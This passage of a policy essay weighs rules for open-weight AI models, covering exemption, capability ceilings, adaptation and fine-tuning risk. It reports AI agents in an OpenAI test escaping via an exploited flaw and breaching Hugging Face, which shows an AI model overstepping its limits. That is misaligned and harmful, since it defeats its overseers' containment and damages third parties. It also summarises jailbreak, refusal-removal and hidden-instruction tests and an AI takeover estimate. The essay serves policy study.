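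Responsibility is also hard to assign when several models could each enable the same harm. Meta's 2025 framework applied its "critical" label only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If two models were equally dangerous, each could go unlabeled because the other existed. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

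## The case for one rule for a whole category

Testing each model leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, and comparing releases lets standards slip when a rival is careless. A category rule avoids some of these problems by treating every model with a certain feature alike, but its supporters disagree about which feature matters. Some want governments to leave open models alone as a class, because openness helps competition, research and defence. Others want to stop anyone from publishing the weights of a model above a certain level of capability. Still others expect open models to reach any given level before long, whatever the law says, and want society to prepare for the capability itself.

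Suppose experts agree that a model that solves 60 of the 100 cyberattack tasks would give attackers serious help. Heron Code, the invented model from earlier sections, solves 65. An exemption would let its developer publish the weights, but a ceiling at 60 would forbid it. People who favour preparation would have started strengthening hospitals and power companies when the first closed model reached 60, so the decision about Heron Code would matter less to them.

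### Leaving open models alone

In July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Later that month 25 companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing such restrictions. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) reported that nearly 200 startups had made the same appeal to the White House a day earlier.

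The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but does not request a formal exemption, and it accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Still, its arguments concern open models in general, and they are the best available case for exempting the whole class.

The economic argument is that a startup or university can build on an open model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. This creates competition among the companies that develop models and among those selling chips, cloud computing and applications. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". If Sacks is right, even a reasonable-sounding capability threshold is risky, because closed developers have the most expertise in setting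 one and could push for a level that covers their cheaper rivals. An exemption for the whole category would avoid this risk because there would be no threshold to set.

Open models also give customers more control. A hospital can keep its patient records private, and it can keep using a model even if the supplier raises prices or closes down. Researchers can examine the model's behaviour, look for weaknesses and develop safeguards without asking the developer for permission. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* ties this to trust, since people who depend on a model need to be able to understand and secure it.

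There is also a legal argument. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that proposed safety rules often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, which is often untrue of open development. A duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty version is a burden for developers of closed models but impossible for developers of open ones, so a rule that looks neutral could amount to a ban on open models. In recent Californian debates, open-source developers pointed out such mismatches, and lawmakers changed the bills without giving up their safety goals. That experience supports giving open models different duties rather than exempting them.

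Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models, so all four gain if open models spread. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models and were not among the original signatories, but OpenAI and Google signed later, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

### The breach at Hugging Face

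Nvidia and its co-signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The best example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents from an OpenAI test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted AI agents to use it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

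Hugging Face staff first tried to do the analysis with frontier models through commercial services. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company.

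The agents escaped OpenAI's test when they found and exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So the attack was carried out by a closed developer's models, and the victim used an open model to help understand it.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers of closed models could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less, although the teams would still have to send their data to an outside company. Because the case involved one open model that was already available, it is good evidence that a ban on all open models would have hurt a defender, but much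 weaker evidence that the next, more capable model should be exempt from review.

Other evidence for the defensive value of open models comes mostly from people who promote them. Sacks noted that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai calls this an "open shield" but acknowledges that it cannot control how people use or modify a model once the weights are public. The article also reports that researchers at the security company Dream had just found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

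Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. They disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own computers, so it could use GLM-5.2 during an emergency. A small hospital that downloaded the same model would probably not know how to use it.

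### Exemption whatever the tests show

An exemption for the whole class would cover a model however dangerous it proved in testing. If Heron Code solved 95 of the 100 tasks instead of 65, its developer could still publish it. Competition and privacy would be as valuable as before, but they are benefits of openness in general, and someone would have to show that they outweigh the danger from this model.

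Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that the defensive argument holds in every field. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he wrote that broad access seems at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Biology worries him most, because a sufficiently capable model might let attackers quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials. A defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, and he says Anthropic is not advocating a ban on open models as a category.

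Supporters of openness reply that closed models are not safe by default either. Nvidia and its co-signatories point out that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Nvidia adds in a separate blog post, quoted by Axios, that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". This is a fair objection to rules that single out open models, but a less persuasive reason to exempt them, because it supports a rule that tests both kinds equally well.

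The letter proposes protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". With most products, regulators can wait for evidence of harm and then order a recall, but an open model can't be recalled after release. If the signatories would accept a laboratory demonstration of harm before release, their position is close to that of people who want to test each model.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives a different reason to leave the class legal. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and an American ban would leave them on the internet for the rest of the world to build on. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to prefer such models in some of its purchasing. The leading closed developers could also sell the right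 to train open models on their outputs. Hedlin hopes the new models would spread better safeguards around the world, including ones that users cannot easily remove. This is a strong argument against a ban, but it does not support an exemption, since the government would have to test each model before paying for it. Hedlin also expects open models to need a safety regime of their own.

### Greenblatt's estimate

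The case for a ceiling starts from the fact that nobody can undo an open release. If a model is dangerous enough, one bad outcome could exceed all the benefits of publishing it, and there is little point in weighing each release separately. In the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to work out how dangerous a model must be for this to hold. He gives one of the few public estimates of how many people an open model might kill, and argues that the most obvious place for a ceiling is probably too low.

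Anthropic's warning about its closed model Opus 4 prompted Greenblatt's post on models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological weapons. He estimates that if developers released such models with open weights, about 100,000 more people would die each year, on average, than if the only such models were closed and had good safeguards.

Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt takes Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, as a typical severe pandemic, and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give

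30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths a year.

Reaching an average of 100,000 deaths a year requires either an increase of about 0.33% or some allowance for pandemics much worse than Covid-19. Greenblatt stresses that the worst outcomes account for a large part of the risk. In most years, deaths would be far below the average, possibly zero.

Greenblatt then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To make up for this, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model closed, and he doubts that it would. These numbers alone would justify a ceiling at this level.

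The estimate depends heavily on how many people both want to carry out a biological attack and are at least slightly competent. Greenblatt calls the figure quite uncertain, though he understands that experts in the field would give a similar one. Publicity could raise it, because one well-known attack might inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. The estimate also assumes that safeguards on closed models mostly work. If attackers could easily get the same help from a closed model, publishing the weights would add fewer deaths. A reader on the forum compared the estimate with deaths from epidemics and pandemics since 1900, which are equivalent to about 2.4 million a year at today's population. Greenblatt's 100,000 would be an increase of around 4%.

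### Benefits on the other side of the scale

Despite these numbers, Greenblatt thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. His main worry is that far more powerful AI systems will later escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open models let researchers outside the big companies study a model's internal workings, retrain it freely and use versions that don't refuse. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt believes this research and public awareness both reduce the danger from later systems.

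A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, and 100,000 is about one sixteen-thousandth of that. On Greenblatt's figures, a year of open releases would therefore break even if it reduced the later deaths by about 0.006%. This explains how someone can expect 100,000 deaths a year and still not call for a ban. But the result depends heavily on the 20%. If the later danger is a thousand times smaller, open models would have to reduce it by about 6% to break even, which is a lot to expect from extra research and publicity.

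Greenblatt does not fully justify his estimate of the benefits, and he names several things that would shrink them. Companies could give outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Governments and developers might handle the later risks well. Open models could also speed up AI progress in general, which he thinks is probably bad. Because the deaths are likely and the benefits uncertain, he would not campaign for such releases either, and he would call one "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision.

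He would place the ceiling higher. He thinks open release probably becomes harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks the same, though less confidently, about models that can significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons.

Below those levels, Greenblatt wants lighter precautions. He wants developers to remove dangerous virology material from the training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third. He also wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and check their customers, which he thinks could eliminate most of the danger at this early stage, though not once models can help with advanced weapons research. He would find it unacceptable for a company to publish a model at this level without testing it properly and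 trying to reduce the risk.

### The 2026 warnings and the need for a test

By the summer of 2026, people arguing for a ceiling focused mainly on cyberattacks and gave less weight to the benefits. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model that had helped Hugging Face, and found its cyber and biology skills only a few months behind those of two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The test results explain why he considers more than which model is strongest, since a slightly weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that mostly declines.

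On 17 August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3 and warned that open models whose cyber skills match or nearly match the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports the remark, says the alarm may be greater than the threat. The US and British AI safety institutes had found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit on 41 test tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits in Z.ai's own tests, so the Kimi K3 result is only partly reassuring.

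OpenAI, Brockman's company, also has a commercial reason to worry about open rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of those models. SaferAI has no closed models to protect. The underlying concern is widely shared. Developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible possibility, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October.

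A ceiling is a category rule, but applying it requires testing individual models, and the result can depend on the test and the threshold chosen. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and confirms software flaws, with 84.5%. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3 would therefore have exceeded a ceiling of 80% on CyberGym but not one of 60% on ExploitBench. A ceiling still has the problems of vague thresholds and testers with a stake in the result.

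Supporters of a ceiling can accept this and still prefer their rule. Testing only establishes which side of the line a model is on. Once that is settled, a developer can't argue that its model is good for competition, or that a rival's is nearly as dangerous. A cautious rule could also cover doubtful cases. Greenblatt's criticism of unilateral releases, for example, applies to any model with "a reasonable chance" of being above the threshold, so a developer could not rely on the lack of firm proof. But such a rule would also keep some harmless models closed, which would hurt the companies and researchers who would have used them.

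### Preparing for the capability to spread

A ceiling can also fail because it gets harder to enforce every year. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, that some will try, and that society is not ready. But she doesn't think the answer is to keep such models out of circulation indefinitely.

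Her reason is that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of skill falls quickly after somebody first reaches it. A government that wants to watch the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But Toner notes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Helping with a biological weapon takes a fixed level of skill. That skill stays just as dangerous when better models appear, and more people can afford it each year.

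Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first governments could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were enforceable to some extent because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

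Toner therefore wants governments to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a frontier model reaching a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks, and invest in vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

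The idea of adapting to AI is older than her post. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warned that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control hinders good uses as well as bad ones. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

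In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor's co-author on the 2024 paper about marginal risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many kinds of defence, of which training models to behave well is only one, and say that resilience, the most neglected, "must become central". They have founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to work out how to improve it. The new essay focuses on how much danger society can withstand rather than how much each release adds. Society's resilience would matter even if every developer judged its releases perfectly.

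For this group, a test result that indicates danger is mainly a warning to start work on defenses, so mistakes do less harm. If officials wrongly conclude that a closed model can help novices make a virus, they will spend money on screening and vaccines that would be useful anyway.

### Whether there is enough time

Preparation works only if people can build the defences before the capability spreads. They may not have long, since Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skill, as Hedlin reports. The table below shows how a hypothetical six-month gap would affect three defences if work on each began the day a closed model reached the dangerous level. The last column shows what would happen if developers held back open models for another three months.

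| Defence | Months to build | Months exposed, six-month gap | Months exposed, nine-month gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixing known flaws in common software | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining staff at power companies | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Replacing old hospital equipment | 36 | 30 | 27 |

A short delay helps most with defences that are nearly ready. In this example, it protects the power companies completely but does little for the hospitals. Predicting the capability three months in advance and starting work then would have the same effect as the delay. Toner supports both methods. She thinks it is valuable for developers to keep their newest models private for a while, and she wants more trials that measure how much models help novices, because such trials give early warning. In 2025 she believed the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

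Amodei's comparison with Operation Warp Speed is the hardest case for this approach. If a defence takes years to develop and an open model arrives in months, society is exposed for most of those years, however early officials notice the danger. Greenblatt's view of DNA screening is more encouraging, since new rules for suppliers need not take as long as a new vaccine. But he expects screening to work only at the first stage, so it would give slower defences time to develop and could not replace them.

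Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace at which AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. This is reassuring about many of AI's effects, but defence also depends on organisations, including hospitals, utilities and government agencies with tight budgets. A small criminal group can adopt a new model without anyone's approval. Defenders could therefore fall behind, much as Papadatos fears. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why institutions need reform. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

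Toner does not promise that her strategy will succeed. Someone might find a way to make already public models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or critical infrastructure might prove too hard to overhaul. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not expect things to go well. She still thinks preparation is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access permanently, because the restrictions would also fail and would leave society with fewer defences. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that act against human control, and for those she is more open to measures aimed at the frontier, such as export limits on advanced chips.

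## Whether test results still hold after others modify the model

Toner fears that someone might make already public models much better at hacking, a possibility that also complicates classifying models one at a time. Developers test a model before release, but outsiders can train it further, and the published scores may not apply to the modified version. Tests before release are a sound basis for classification if further training adds little capability, but if it adds a lot, a model correctly rated as low-risk could be made dangerous within months.

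Outsiders can make a model more willing to help with harmful tasks, more skilled at them, or both. Willingness is fairly easy to measure, since a tester needs only a list of requests and a way to grade the answers. A tester can find out how much skill outsiders could add only by training the model further, and few developers have published the results of doing so.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

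When Google and Meta released earlier open models, they estimated the danger by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that refusal rates describe only the version the developer releases. OpenAI was preparing to publish gpt-oss-120b, and they wanted to know how dangerous a capable person intent on misuse could make it.

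The researchers imagined a misuser who has technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this person, they made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and then versions with further training in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third field in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change this.

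They compared the results with those of three open models that were already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by working around its safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so if the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it was probably below High too.

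The table shows how the version trained for biology did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Task | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how and troubleshooting | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
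| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in procedures that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |

Results on the Gryphon test depended on which version of gpt-oss was tested. The released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the 20% that OpenAI uses as an approximate score for human experts. On ProtocolQA, where an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54%, the modified version still scored below the experts, even though the researchers had concentrated on that weakness.

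OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. The finding that the model stayed below o3 therefore comes only from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had just begun to treat a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so there was less room for error in this field than in cybersecurity, where even its best models were well below High.

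In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. The modified model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. The researchers also built five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. They expected a human professional to manage all five, but every model they tested, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

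Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the cyber scores, and none added more than four percentage points. Removing the model's refusals made no difference because the released version had never refused the cyber tasks. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional challenges. A well-funded group could make that many tries on its own computers, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on someone else's network probably could not.

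"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Limits of the 2025 result

The researchers modified gpt-oss but not the other open models, so the comparison is uneven. With the same treatment, DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model might have matched gpt-oss in biology. This strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk, since gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores indicate. But the results are less reassuring about open models as a group, because the other models could also be more dangerous than measured.

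The researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss. They had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and a determined group might have done better with both. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some scores could have been off by several points. But they worked with OpenAI's own training systems, an important advantage over most people who would misuse the model. It is hard to say whether the limitations or this advantage mattered more.

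OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, because it wanted to release the model. It reduced this problem by involving SecureBio, taking comments from outside groups and publishing the study. As a sensible precaution, it described its training methods only in outline and did not share the modified models, so outsiders can check the reasoning more easily than the scores.

The cybersecurity result is the most out of date. In October 2026 the security company Irregular reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular's scenarios differ from OpenAI's five networks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but open models no longer fail every such task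 without hints. OpenAI's comparison with o3 is also out of date. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity, but a year later OpenAI rated Astra as Critical.

Even for gpt-oss, the study measured what one team could do with the weights in the summer of 2025. People still have those weights, and training methods have improved since. The result may still be roughly right, but a low score from 2025 is weaker evidence about what someone could do with the model now.

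### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

A more recent case suggests that further training can sometimes add a lot of capability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The title of the announcement, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), includes the phrase "Emergent Cyber Capabilities". eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, according to Z.ai, both models share one base model and all the gains came from post-training.

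The largest reported change was on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's tests. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the test uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each flaw has up to 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code to running code of the model's own choosing, and the score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches.

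Both numbers come from the developer, but there are good reasons to believe the rise was real. CAISI itself scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Kimi K3 at 32%. Z.ai had reported 32.2% for Kimi K3, so its version of the test does not seem unusually generous. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also put GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

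General test scores would have given little sign of this. Between the two versions, Z.ai's model rose from 53 to 60 points on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks. That is a solid improvement of about 13%, but the ExploitBench score more than doubled. A regulator who relied on general ability to decide when to retest could have missed the change that mattered most.

Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not set out to make it so much better at exploiting them. Wallace and colleagues had warned that training a model for legitimate work such as science or cybersecurity can also give it hazardous skills. So an outsider might make an open model more dangerous without intending to, and might publish the result without running the tests that would reveal the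 danger.

### Classifying a base model by its first release

Suppose a regulator classifies each base model by the scores of the first version its developer releases, and counts a score of 50% or more on ExploitBench as hazardous. GLM-5.2's score would have put the base model well below that threshold. GLM-5.3 would have inherited the lower classification despite scoring above 50%. OpenAI and Meta use similar shortcuts for models derived from their own earlier models, but their exceptions for larger changes should apply in a case like this.

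Treating GLM-5.3 as a new model avoids the problem, and Z.ai did report its scores before publishing the weights. GLM-5.2 is harder to deal with because its weights had already been public for two months when Z.ai announced that the same base model could support a much higher score. The earlier score of 24.4% was accurate for the version that CAISI and Z.ai tested, but nobody could have worked out from it how much further the model could improve.

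A regulator could allow for this with a safety margin. If the line is at 50% and the margin is 30 points, the size of the rise in this case, the regulator would hold back any open model that scores 20% or more. That would have stopped GLM-5.2 and also Kimi K3, which scored about 32% and never achieved the most severe kind of exploit in the American and British tests. A margin this large would come close to banning leading open models, and one pair of models is little evidence for choosing it.

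A smaller margin might be enough if the regulator were worried only about criminals with modest budgets. This depends on how many people could do what Z.ai did.

### Who could repeat the improvement

Most misusers could not do what Z.ai did. Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 and employed the people who knew it best. According to CAISI, the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Even the unusually well-equipped misuser that OpenAI imagined would have had a small budget by comparison.

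The two cases are therefore compatible. A large but limited effort hardly changed the cyber scores of gpt-oss, while a developer's full effort more than doubled one of GLM's. Spending is not the only possible reason for the difference, since GLM-5.2 is several times larger than gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai was working a year later, and the two companies used different tests. Either model might have responded differently to the other company's methods.

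Executive Order 14110 covered models that someone could "easily" modify into dangerous ones. Few people would call Z.ai's work easy, so the GLM case alone would not have put GLM-5.2 under that definition. But the "easily" standard suits some misusers better than others. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, and a state intelligence agency may have as much money and staff as a developer. For such an agency, Z.ai's result is a reasonable guide to what further training could achieve. For a small criminal group, the gpt-oss study is probably the better guide, though most such groups lack the budget even for that work.

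Small groups can still benefit when others improve a model. Once a company publishes an improved version, a misuser only has to download it and find computers to run it on. For example, anyone who wanted a better hacking model than GLM-5.2 in the autumn of 2026 could switch to GLM-5.3. A regulator who assumes that misusers are poor should also ask who else is likely to improve the model and share the result.

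Users can sometimes get more from a model without changing it, by letting it work longer. Baptista and Chen reported that in Z.ai's timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours and 130 after six. The closed model Claude Mythos 5 went from 181 tasks to 247. A developer has to stop a test at some point, but someone with the weights can keep running the model for as long as they can pay for the computers. The gain from extra time is smaller than the gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, but it requires no expertise.

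### Tests of refusals and filters

A misuser may not need to add any skills to the model if it is already capable enough. The risk then depends on whether its safeguards prevent harmful use. People with the weights can remove the refusals a developer has trained into an open model. Testers still measure refusals because many users will run the model unmodified or use it through a company that hosts it.

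Three organisations published such measurements in the summer and autumn of 2026. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. SaferAI tested the same model, and The Next Web reported its results in August. On 29 September, Anthropic published its tests of the newer model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

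| Tester | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most requests |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench | Never refused |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
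| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks | Never refused |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Simple attempts to get past its safeguards, in simulated misuse | Safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time |

The requests in CAISI's first two tests were different, which could explain why the results look contradictory. In the first test, each request stated a harmful aim, such as sabotage or getting past someone's defences. CAISI did this because many cyber tasks have legitimate uses, and a refusal would otherwise be hard to interpret. The exploit-building tasks had no overtly malicious framing, and the model never declined, working on each for up to 300 turns. GLM-5.2 seems to have refused because of the stated purpose rather than the danger of the work, so a misuser who did not state a harmful purpose would have met few refusals.

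This probably also explains most of the difference between CAISI's and SaferAI's results. If SaferAI's cyber tasks resembled ExploitBench more than CAISI's list of malicious requests, their cyber findings are consistent, and GLM-5.2 could refuse most cyber requests in one test and none in the other. Their biology findings do seem to differ. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was more cautious than other Chinese models, while SaferAI recorded no refusals. SaferAI's dual-use questions may have sounded more innocent than the ones CAISI chose.

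CAISI picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, and even the one it picked for GLM-5.2 often made the answers less detailed, which is another sign of strength. Detail matters because a model can agree to help and then give an answer that is too vague to use. For the biology questions, though, CAISI scored only compliance and detail, not whether the answers were correct. A confident, detailed and wrong answer would therefore count as a failure of the safeguards even if it would mislead an attacker.

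Some safeguards protect a model's honest users from other people. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 tasks involving made-up emails, calendars and documents, and hid instructions in them that tried to take control of the model. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI used succeeded, although GLM-5.2 was less resistant than the US models to attacks tailored to it. Such safeguards don't stop someone who deliberately misuses the model, but their value to honest users supports MacCarthy's view that reviewers should test the safeguards of open models too.

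### Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3

Anthropic reports the most alarming numbers, and it has a commercial interest in them because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues also report that the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A company that has spent years strengthening its own defences is likely to do well on tests it designed, so an independent laboratory should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

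Anthropic's main finding is still plausible. It fits SaferAI's results for the previous version, and SaferAI has no model to sell. Anthropic also acknowledges that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders, which it had no commercial reason to mention. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks looks least consistent with Anthropic's result, but CAISI tested an earlier model with different prompts.

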